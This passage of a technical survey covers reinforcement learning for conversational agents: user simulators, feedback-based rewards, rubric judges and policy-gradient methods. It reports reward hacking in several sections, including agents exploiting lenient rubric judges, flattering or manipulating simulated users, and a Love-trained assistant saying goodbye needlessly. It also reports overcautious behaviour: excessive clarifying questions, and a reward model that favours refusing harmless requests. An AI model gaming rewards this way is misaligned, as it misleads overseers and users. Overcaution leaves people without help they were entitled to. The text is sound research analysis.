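| Fine-tuned user | 68.4% | 63.9% | 60.0% | 58.5% | – | 61.5% |

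The untrained agent met 51.1% of the requirements. The agent trained with real openings beat the one trained with the plain role-played user 55.2% of the time, so real openings clearly helped. Adding personas produced a win rate of only 51.0% over real openings alone, which is within the margin of error. The agent trained with the fine-tuned user beat the real-openings agent 60.0% of the time. Both had trained on conversations with real first messages, so that gain must come from the later messages.

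The agent trained with the fine-tuned user outperformed the one trained with the plain role-played user most in creative writing, where it met 12.9 points more of the requirements, and in role play (11.8 points). The two agents did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding, where the user's behavior probably matters less because the tasks often have a correct answer.

WildBench may somewhat favor the fine-tuned simulator, because its test requests come from the same website as the simulator's training data. This could partly explain why the win rate over the untrained agent was 68% on WildBench and 58% with the study's participants.

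Using a larger simulator helped more with fine-tuning than with role-playing. When the simulator role-played personas, replacing the 14-billion-parameter model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one raised the agent's win rate over the untrained model only from 61.3% to 63.3%. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced agents with win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%, all higher than with either role-playing simulator. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but not more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model predicts real messages better.

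### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

Many earlier projects tested an agent with the same simulated user that had trained it. Suh and colleagues tested every agent with every simulated user to find out what problems this practice misses. They also added a second fine-tuned user, which was trained on later WildChat conversations with other versions of ChatGPT and was not used to train the agents. The judges' scores range from 0 to 100 and are comparable only within a column, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others.

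| Agent trained with | Tested with plain role-play | Tested with personas | Tested with fine-tuned user | Tested with second fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.5 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Plain role-played user | 88.5 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play, personas | 87.6 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

Testing the agent trained with the plain role-played user only on that same user would show a gain of 20 points and almost no difference between the training methods. With the second fine-tuned user, the same agent scores almost ten points lower than the agent trained with the fine-tuned user. In conversations with the fine-tuned user, the agent trained with that user and the real-openings agent both scored lower at later turns, but the real-openings agent declined faster, so the gap between them widened.

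The unfamiliar simulators ranked the agents in the same order as people did, but exaggerated the gains. The agent trained with the plain role-played user still scored about 12 points above the untrained agent with either fine-tuned user, while human participants showed no preference between the two agents.

### UserRL

Qian and colleagues built eight environments, or "gyms", for agents that have to get information out of a user. In TravelGym, the agent must discover a traveller's preferences, search for flights, hotels and other services, and choose among the results. It receives a reward of 0.2 for a question that uncovers a preference or for a valid search, 1 for choosing the best option, and 0.8 for choosing an acceptable one. A language model classifies each of the agent's questions before answering it, and questions that are too vague receive no reward.

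The researchers trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in five of the gyms and held out three for testing. Qwen3-32B simulated the user during training because a commercial model would have cost too much, and GPT-4o simulated the user in the tests. The best 8-billion-parameter agent scored 0.57 on TravelGym, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o as the agent and 0.17 for an untrained Qwen3-32B. Agents generally did better when GPT-4o was also the training user, but that gain may come from training and testing with the same simulated user.

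Five computer-science PhD students then replaced the simulated user in two guessing games. In one, where the agent guesses what the user is thinking of, the 8-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 0.56 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with the students. GPT-4o mostly answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while the students sometimes gave hints, despite instructions not to reveal the answer.

Qian and colleagues call this a preliminary test. The students did not interact with an untrained model, so the test can't show that reinforcement learning made the agents better with people. It does show that real users are not always harder to work with than simulated ones. They were harder in τ-bench, where the simulated customers were too forthcoming, and easier in a game whose simulated player could barely speak.

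### Less cooperative users

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, keep the role-playing model but search automatically for better personas. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates persona instructions. The search favours programs whose simulated users resemble real ones on 19 features, such as message length and how often they push back, and cover the range of real behaviour. The comparison data for the airline and retail tasks were 495 conversations with real people. The resulting instructions tell the simulated user, for example, to leave the order number out of the opening message or to answer only one question at a time.

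In a blind test on retail conversations, annotators judged these simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator. The researchers also trained two versions of a 31-billion-parameter agent to imitate successful conversations, one using only the standard simulator and one also using the new personas. This training was supervised, so it is not direct evidence about online reinforcement learning.

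In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained with the new personas completed 36.4% of tasks, and the other agent completed 29.5%. Participants reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of the first agent's chats and 18.6% of the other's. If the chats were split about evenly, the difference in task success is roughly eight chats, which could easily be due to chance. The difference in unwanted actions is somewhat less likely to be due to chance.

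MIMESIS goes further and trains the simulator itself to be difficult. Its two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, first learn from human conversations, including some in which people recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Reinforcement learning then rewards the simulator for showing 13 realistic behaviours at suitable moments, including judging the agent by an unstated standard and gradually changing the requirements.

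The researchers used this simulator to train an agent with GRPO in the UserRL gyms and trained another agent with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine, even GPT-5.6, a close relative of GPT-5.5, and averaged 29.5 against 26.1. Adding feedback based on the simulator's private thoughts raised the average to 31.1. All nine test users were language models, so it is unknown whether the advantage holds with real people.

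### Simulators that also give the marks

Using a separate judge increases the computing power needed for training. In Suh and colleagues' runs, the judges occupied four of the eight graphics processors, twice as many as the agent. Naous and colleagues avoided using a separate judge by training simulators to evaluate the agent themselves. Before each new message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the agent's last response and rates it from 1 to 5.

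In the WildChat data, about 85% of users' follow-up messages contained neither criticism nor praise, so Gemini 3.1 Pro had to guess the users' private thoughts and ratings for the training data. On 909 conversations that people had rated themselves, the 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 with theirs, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. Even the simulator's ratings are therefore a weak guide to what any particular person thinks.

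The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent and tested it on WildBench. It met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 41.1% after training with this simulator and an external judge, and 41.4% after training on the simulator's own ratings. The last two results are too close to tell apart, but training on the simulator's ratings used less than half the computation.

The same experiment supports fine-tuned simulators less strongly than Suh and colleagues' results do. With an external judge, the agent trained with a prompted user met 39.8% of the requirements, and the agent trained with a user fine-tuned without private ratings met 40.6%. Suh and colleagues found a gap of about five points between their comparable simulators. The simulators here were much smaller, at 4 billion parameters, which may partly explain the smaller gap.

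Combining the user and the judge also removes a safeguard, because an independent judge might mark down an agent that has learned to flatter a gullible simulated user. Other experiments have shown that agents can learn to manipulate when simulated users reward harmful replies.

### Choosing and testing a simulator

For open-ended conversation, the best-supported simulator is one fine-tuned on real messages. The choice is harder for a booking agent. Suh and colleagues expect their fine-tuned user simulator to struggle in τ-bench, where instructions can run to thousands of tokens, because it learned to follow only a short statement of the goal. Role-played customers with personas drawn from real conversations may work better there. Before training, a developer can run a fixed agent with real and simulated customers and compare the success rates. A gap like 64% versus 83% is a reason to change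 the simulator.

Published quality scores are a less reliable check. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten kinds of fault, such as changing the user's goal, and applied evaluation methods from four earlier projects. No method detected more than six. All four missed users who favoured one agent, and some combined scores were higher for users told to accept broken work. The researchers' own measures caught all ten faults, though they had designed them with these failures in mind. When they compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, the simulator that behaved most like the original users did not rank agents most accurately.

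Current results give less support for adding more simulators. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, adding a mixture of personas to real openings helped little, while a single fine-tuned simulated user helped considerably. A team that mixes simulated users should give the same persona to every attempt that GRPO compares. Otherwise, an agent can score lower because it was assigned an impatient customer.

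The WildChat simulator learned from English conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and those users may have little in common with an airline's customers. Like a reward model, the simulator becomes outdated as the agent changes. As one remedy, Suh and colleagues propose starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only the next few turns. This limits the simulator's errors but gives the agent less chance to learn that an early question can help much later. Collecting new conversations from time to time avoids that problem but requires involving people again.

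For testing, a developer should reserve a simulator built from different people's messages, along with judge models not used in training. Suh and colleagues split the WildChat data by user, so that no one's messages appeared in both training and testing. Real users should make the final comparison, in large enough numbers to estimate win rates precisely. Even with at least 90 participants for each pair of agents, the win rates in Suh and colleagues' study had a margin of error of about four points, and halving that would take roughly four times as many people.

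## Turning human judgements into a reward

Paid annotators, customers and language models acting as judges can score the same conversation very differently. A customer may give an airline's agent a high score for waiving a fee against the rules, while an annotator who knows the rules would mark the conversation down.

### The available signals

| Signal | How common it is | Cost | Main bias | How an agent can influence it |
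|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' comparisons | As many as the developer pays for | High | Annotators follow the developer's guidelines and have no trip of their own at stake | Longer or better-formatted replies |
| Ratings | Rare from users, on demand from annotators | Low from users, high from annotators | People use the same scale differently | Flattery, or asking for a good rating |
| Emoji reactions | Very rare | Very low | Warm and emotional exchanges attract more of them | A cheerful tone |
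| Later behaviour, such as copying a reply or returning next week | Available for every user, sometimes after a delay | Very low | Much of it has causes other than the reply | Pressure to buy or to keep talking |
| Written corrections | Common in longer conversations | Low, but a model has to interpret them | Mostly complaints, some of them about correct refusals | Giving in to whatever the user demands |
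| A language model judging by a rubric | Every reply | Computing power | The judge's errors and gaps in the rubric | Text that only appears to meet a criterion |

Comparisons remain the standard signal partly because both replies answer the same request. A thumbs-up on a single reply may only mean that the request was easy or the customer was in a good mood. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how well a reward model learns without pairs. They kept one reply from each pair in a public annotated dataset and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels predicted annotators' choices only 3% less accurately than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs. Missing pairs therefore seem a minor problem when labels are plentiful. But the labels came from annotators, so the test doesn't measure the biases of ordinary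 users.

Annotators are limited by judging requests that aren't their own. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their past conversations. About 50% preferred expansive answers and 36% concise ones, while 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. A guideline that tells annotators to reward thoroughness would favour users who want expansive or expert-level answers over those who want concise or beginner-level ones.

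Users' behaviour reflects their own needs, but inaction is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copied reply as one that the user both liked and acted on. Suppose 60% of customers like a flight summary and 5% of those copy it. Then only 3% of all customers copy it, and a reward model that counts the other 97% as dissatisfied is wrong about the 57% who liked it but didn't copy it. The reward will also favour the kinds of reply that people act on more often, even when they like all kinds equally.

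Business outcomes measure preference even less directly. *TRACER* (2026) found that better responses in simulated customer-service dialogues did not necessarily lead to more sales. An airline that rewarded its agent for completed bookings might therefore make it pushier.

### What users write back

Written corrections contain more information than ratings because they often explain what was wrong. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify users' messages in WildChat. It labelled 26.5% as new attempts that refined the request or gave feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) analysed follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 17% were negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral.

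These counts differ more than they seem to. Excluding opening messages, Jin and colleagues' 26.5% becomes about 36% of follow-ups, twice Peng and colleagues' share of complaints. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. "Make it a morning flight" could be a complaint about the agent's first offer or just the next step in planning a trip. Detection is also unreliable: in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message in 108 conversations by hand, and a prompted GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback.

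Researchers have turned corrections into training signals in three ways. In one, Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its reply to address the user's correction, then used the rewrite as the preferred reply and the original as the rejected one. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original. They had also replaced ChatGPT's replies with a Llama model's to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, so some corrections may not fit the replies they were paired with. In a separate test on mathematics, simulated users pointed out faulty steps that human annotators had identified. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

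*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) skips the rewrite. In its example, a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds a sentence, and the user complains. The method computes the probability of each token in the original reply twice, once with the complaint in the context and once without it. If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the log ratio is ln 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. The signal depends on how the model understands the complaint, so training will push the model in the wrong direction if it misunderstands.

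Peng and colleagues instead trained a reward model on 186,000 replies, graded by the user's next message from 1 for rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. The model estimates the probability that the grade y exceeds each level, and the reward is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On the older RewardBench, it scored 86.0%, compared with the best conventional score of 95.1%. For the same amount of data, feedback from more users produced a better model.

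Users also complain about refusals that are correct. Peng and colleagues found and relabelled just 572 such complaints. Without this step, their smaller model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, but its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The relabelling therefore seems to have made the model favour refusals in general, even of some harmless requests.

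Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for complying with harmful requests, often to encourage it to continue. They also found that training models on replies rewritten to address users' complaints improved results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. A developer who uses corrections needs separate checks that an agent follows its rules, because a customer may well thank a booking agent for breaking them.

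### Language models as judges

A model judge can score every reply without waiting for a user to react. The simplest version gives each reply a mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead gave the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for that particular request. With weight w_j for criterion j, and c_j equal to 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

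r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. For the customer with a basic economy ticket, the essential criterion might be explaining that the ticket can't be changed, the important one offering to cancel and rebook, the optional one mentioning the new price, and the pitfall promising a refund. A reply that meets every criterion except the offer to rebook scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. One that omits only the price scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90.

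The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Results were best when the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which avoids choosing numerical weights but makes the mark harder to explain. On a sample of 1,000 test conversations, the model scored 23.9% after training on plain marks. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge compared each reply with a reference answer, and to 35.9% when it used rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers. When the rubrics were written without reference answers, the score was 32.0%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from access to a good answer, and many requests to a booking agent have no reference answer.

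GPT-4o-mini graded the replies in both training and the main tests, so some of the agent's gains could have come from learning what that judge misses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) later checked judges of this kind against three stronger models. At regular points in training, it measured what share of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three stronger models rejected. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was crediting a two-part criterion when the reply met only one part. A booking agent might get full credit for "states the fee and asks for consent" after stating only the fee.

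A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Even with the stronger judge, models grading by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models grading without it preferred the untrained one. The trained policy's replies had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Noise tends to cancel out over many replies, but a bias such as a preference for long answers rewards the same fault every time. To make such biases harder to exploit, *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a panel of judges and makes their disagreement part of the reward, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best.

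Model judges can also miss improvements that people notice. In *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred a trained agent to GPT-4o in only about 40% of comparisons and rated many others as ties. Human annotators preferred the same agent in over 70% of 77 dialogues. Before training, a developer can have people judge a few hundred conversations and check how often the model judge agrees with them.

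### One turn or the whole conversation

Suppose a customer writes, "I need to get to Boston on Friday." One agent offers the cheapest flight, and another asks what time the customer has to arrive. An annotator who sees only these replies will probably prefer the offer, because the question hasn't yet given the customer a flight. But if half the customers need to arrive in the morning and half in the evening, any one flight suits only half of them. An agent that asks first and then offers the right flight could satisfy nearly everyone.

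Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that language models rarely ask clarifying questions because judgements are collected this way. In their alternative, each annotator answers the clarifying question and sees the model's next reply before judging. The preferred first reply is the one that leads to the right answer for the most people, and a tie goes to the direct answer. The tie-break discourages pointless questions. For example, if every customer wanted a morning flight, the agent should offer one without asking.

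The researchers tested the idea on factual questions with several possible meanings, using language models to simulate the users' answers. It improved F1, which measures how well the model's answers match the expected ones, by 4% to 5% compared with judging the first reply alone. It also made the model 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask a clarifying question.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations. They score a reply m by the average result of the conversations that could follow it:

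MR(m) = E[R*(conversation so far, m, simulated future turns)].

R* rewards task success and an engaging conversation, as rated by a model judge, and penalizes length. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user in future turns. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and compute.

One of their examples shows how much the choice matters. A user asked for a program to split a text file into words without specifying how. One reply guessed the missing details and produced incorrect code, while the other asked about them. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. A measure of immediate task success gave both replies zero, since one was wrong and the other contained no code. Only the score that included future turns clearly favoured the question.

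Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with an anonymous assistant. Users of the trained model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the untrained model and finished 10.4% faster. This is good evidence that training on simulated conversations can help real people. But none of the participants used a model trained on immediate rewards, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking ahead. The researchers made that comparison only with simulated users.

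The trained model also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it did so in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

Judging whole conversations doesn't guarantee a better agent. Suh and colleagues compared multi-turn training with a simulated user against training on single replies to real conversation histories. Multi-turn training consistently matched or beat the simpler method only when the simulated user had learned from real users' messages. With a less realistic simulated user, the benefit of looking ahead may not make up for the loss of real context.

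Rewards that arrive during a conversation can also be combined in different ways. In UserRL's guessing game, a good question earns no reward itself but makes the right guess more likely. When Qian and colleagues gave each turn only its own reward, training quickly collapsed. Giving every turn equal credit, based on a score for the whole conversation, worked better. When that score was a plain sum of rewards, the 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.508 across the eight gyms, compared with 0.565 when later rewards were discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.81 on the third turn and 0.59 on the sixth, so the agent benefits from making progress early.

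Existing preference data are poorly suited to training reward models to judge whole conversations. *MUSIC* (2025) points out that the conversations compared in standard datasets usually differ only in the final turn. These datasets therefore provide little training in recognising a conversation that went wrong earlier.

### Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback at Meta

Han and colleagues trained Meta's chat assistant on its users' reactions. They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They considered thumbs up, thumbs down and the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message.

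To choose a feedback signal, the team examined which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for how much each person had used the assistant on that first day. Users whose first-day Love rate was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. The team chose Love, although this correlation doesn't show that getting people to react more would make them stay.

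Users gave a Love reaction to only about 0.1% of messages, so the team raised the share of loved replies to 10% in its million-example training set to give the reward model enough positive training examples. The model, a classifier based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, took up to ten turns of conversation as input and estimated the probability that the latest reply would get a Love reaction. On later conversations, it scored a random loved reply above a random unloved one 85% of the time, but it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

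The team then checked whether the classifier could predict how a new model would do with users. They took ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained directly for Love reactions, and computed each one's average score on the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions measured in live A/B tests, which makes the classifier a useful check before release. But these models were never trained on the score, so the correlation can't show that the score stays reliable for a model that is trained on it.

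Han and colleagues combined three reward models to train a policy that started as a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model was trained on annotators' comparisons, the safety model on annotators' judgements of harmful replies, and the Love model on data from users. At each step, the policy generated four replies to a prompt and the relevant reward model scored them. The update then made the highest-scoring reply more likely, subject to a KL penalty.

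The helpfulness and safety weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the Love weight changed. Each version then answered at least a million live prompts.

| Version | Love weight | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Wrongful refusals | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
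| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

The gains start from a very low base. Out of a million messages, about 1,000 received a Love reaction with the baseline, 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain is 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

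The effect on retention is probably tiny. The aggressive version raised the Love rate by 0.028 percentage points. Even if the correlation with retention were entirely causal, that increase would raise the odds of a user staying by only about 0.02%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as largely maintained, but their figures show losses in both. They report helpfulness losses of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but percentage changes in Bradley-Terry scores aren't meaningful; only differences between scores are. The moderate version scored 0.07 below the baseline, which corresponds to a 52% preference for the baseline's replies. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below, which corresponds to 56%. Safety violations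 rose by more than a percentage point in both versions.

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward classifier learned this association, and the policy learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation had been pleasant. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's messages made no sense.

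Both Love-trained versions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question such as "How can I help you further?" A booking agent trained this way might also ask about arrival times less often, although the experiment did not test that.

Using separate prompts for each objective may have contributed. For prompts from the Love set, the helpfulness model did not affect which reply won. Han and colleagues suggest counting Love only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a goodbye is rewarded only where it makes sense. They had also tried filtering out training examples in which users disliked a correct refusal, but this barely reduced the classifier's bias against refusals, so they relied on the safety model to counteract it.

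The moderate version seems a reasonable compromise for a companion chatbot, but for a booking agent, warmth is less useful and a drop in helpfulness does more harm. A later Meta team decided against training directly on user signals, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training.

### Rewarding questions that users care about

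A user who can't judge an agent's finished work may still know whether its questions matter. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, apply this idea to people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. Their agent divides the project into topics and asks questions, which the user answers by choosing or ranking options, or by replying "DontCare" or "DontKnow". Another model then turns the answers into a requirements document.

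The reward is minus the share of "DontCare" replies. If a user gives that reply to two of eight questions, the reward is −0.25. This could help discourage a booking agent from asking needless questions, as CollabLLM learned to do. But "DontKnow" carries no penalty, so an agent could still ask questions that the user doesn't understand. It could also avoid the penalty by asking only about things that almost everyone cares about.

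A fine-tuned language model played the user throughout training, although the paper describes this as learning from online human feedback. When human annotators agreed on an answer, the simulated user gave the same one 70.7% of the time. A language model also graded the finished documents by the share of the user's hidden requirements each met.

Training on the user reward alone raised this share from 0.527 to 0.536. An appendix gives the starting score as 0.532, which matches the average over the document's five parts, so the gain may be even smaller. The score rose on the two parts used in training but fell on two of the other three. Adding an "expert" reward raised the overall score to 0.559, but the expert was another language model that compared the agent's work with the hidden requirements, a list of what each customer wants that a real airline would not have.

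The only real user was a hired non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5 asking the questions. The documents matched the requirements better as the conversation went on, which suggests that the questioning method can work with a person. However, the agent did not learn from this user's answers, so the study provides no direct evidence about reinforcement learning from real non-experts.

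## Updating the agent over many turns

A developer with one score for a ten-turn conversation has to decide how much of the score to assign to each turn and use it to update the model's weights. Common methods differ in the feedback they need, the extra networks they require and how they divide the credit.

### The policy gradient

Most of these methods start from the policy gradient, an estimate of how to change the weights so that the average reward goes up. For a conversation of several turns it is

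g = E[ Σ_t A_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ].

The term ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of action a_t in state s_t. The advantage A_t measures how much better the action turned out than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves its probability unchanged.

Suppose an agent handles the same booking request four times and the conversations score 8, 6, 5 and 5. Multiplying each conversation's update by its raw score would raise the probability of all four, even the poor ones. Over enough samples, the larger update toward the best conversation would outweigh the others, but the gradient estimate would be very noisy. Subtracting an expected score from each raw score first removes much of this noise.

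### PPO and its clipping

Conversations are slow to generate, so developers would like to make several updates from each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that doing this with the plain policy gradient often changes the policy far too much. Their remedy, PPO, tracks the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the policy being trained and its probability under the policy that generated the batch. It then maximises the average of

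min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ).

With ε at 0.2, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 12% does not improve the objective any further on this batch. If its advantage is negative, the improvement stops once the probability falls to 8%. The minimum in the formula keeps the correction active when an update has gone the wrong way, so a token with a negative advantage that has risen from 10% to 15% still receives the full penalty.

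Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead scored 0.74. With neither, the score was −0.39, because training left the robot much worse than random on one task. The networks were tiny and controlled robot joints, so these results are weak evidence of how much clipping matters for a language model.

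Language-model training usually applies the ratio to each token, and small changes multiply across the output. If every token in a 20-token question became 1.2 times as likely, the whole question would become about 38 times as likely. *CAPO* (2026) describes newer methods that compute one ratio for the whole output. Its own method computes the ratio and assigns credit for each complete action the agent takes.

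PPO usually uses a value network to predict the future reward from any point in the conversation. This network is typically another copy of the language model, so it takes a lot of memory, and it has to learn its predictions while the policy keeps changing.

### GRPO and its group comparison

GRPO does without the value network. It runs the agent several times on the same task and uses the group's average as the expected score:

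A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.

For the four conversations above, the mean is 6 and the differences from it are 2, 0, −1 and −1. The average squared difference is 1.5, so the standard deviation is 1.22. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Every token the agent wrote in the first conversation becomes more likely, the second conversation has no effect, and every token the agent wrote in the last two becomes less likely. The clipped update then works as in PPO.

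Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences. If the scores were 8.1, 8, 8 and 8, the first conversation would get an advantage of 1.73, more than it got for a two-point lead in the earlier example. A lead of 0.1 may just be noise in the reward model. If all four scores were the same, the advantages would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the task. The version Lanchantin and colleagues describe subtracts the mean without dividing. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) keeps the group comparison but weakens the update on tasks where the agent nearly always succeeds and strengthens it for rare successes on hard ones.

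*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, identifies memory as GRPO's main saving over PPO. GRPO needs more samples per prompt, however, because it computes the advantage entirely by comparing samples within a group. In a text environment, each extra sample is a whole conversation with a real or simulated user. A real customer won't repeat the same request for every sample, so in practice GRPO for conversations depends on a simulator or on a reward model that scores alternative replies to one message.

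### Learning from pairs and from thumbs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the advantage with a comparison. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β·log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reward model's score replaced by β times the log ratio between the policy and the reference model. The loss falls when the policy raises the preferred reply, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the rejected one. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the preferred reply's probability and halving the other's brings it down to 0.63.

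The online version generates fresh replies, ranks them and trains on the best and the worst. It would use only two of the four conversations, the one that scored 8 and one that scored 5. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't matter, so a pair scoring 8 and 5 has the same effect as a pair scoring 8 and 7.9.

On mathematics problems with checkable answers, Lanchantin and colleagues found almost no difference between online DPO and GRPO, and both clearly beat offline DPO. Accuracy on the Math500 test was 47.4% before training, 53.7% with offline DPO, 58.7% with online DPO and 58.1% with GRPO. On open-ended requests, the methods' ranking depended on the test and the judge. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, online DPO scored 62.8 and GRPO 59.1 when an older GPT-4 judged the replies, but online DPO scored 50.4 and GRPO 54.3 when GPT-4o did.

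The choice between online DPO and GRPO therefore depends more on practical matters than on these scores. DPO can use replies from an older policy or even another model, which helps when conversations take a long time to collect. Lanchantin and colleagues restricted GRPO to fresh samples because the proof that supports PPO's reuse of old ones assumes a separate advantage for each step, whereas GRPO has only one for the whole reply. But a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward.

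Thumbs-up data has no pairs. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from single replies labelled good or bad. It takes its name from two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Let h be the log ratio log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] for the reply and z the policy's average drift from the reference model. The losses, up to a weight for each kind of label, are

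thumbs up: 1 − σ(β(h − z)), thumbs down: 1 − σ(β(z − h)).

A thumbs-up raises the reply's probability relative to the average drift, z, and a thumbs-down lowers it. The effect fades once the reply is far above z for a thumbs-up, or far below it for a thumbs-down. The weights can correct for unequal numbers of positive and negative labels. In the WildChat follow-ups that Peng and colleagues analysed, complaints outnumbered praise 17 to 1, so a developer might give each positive label about 17 times the weight of a negative one.

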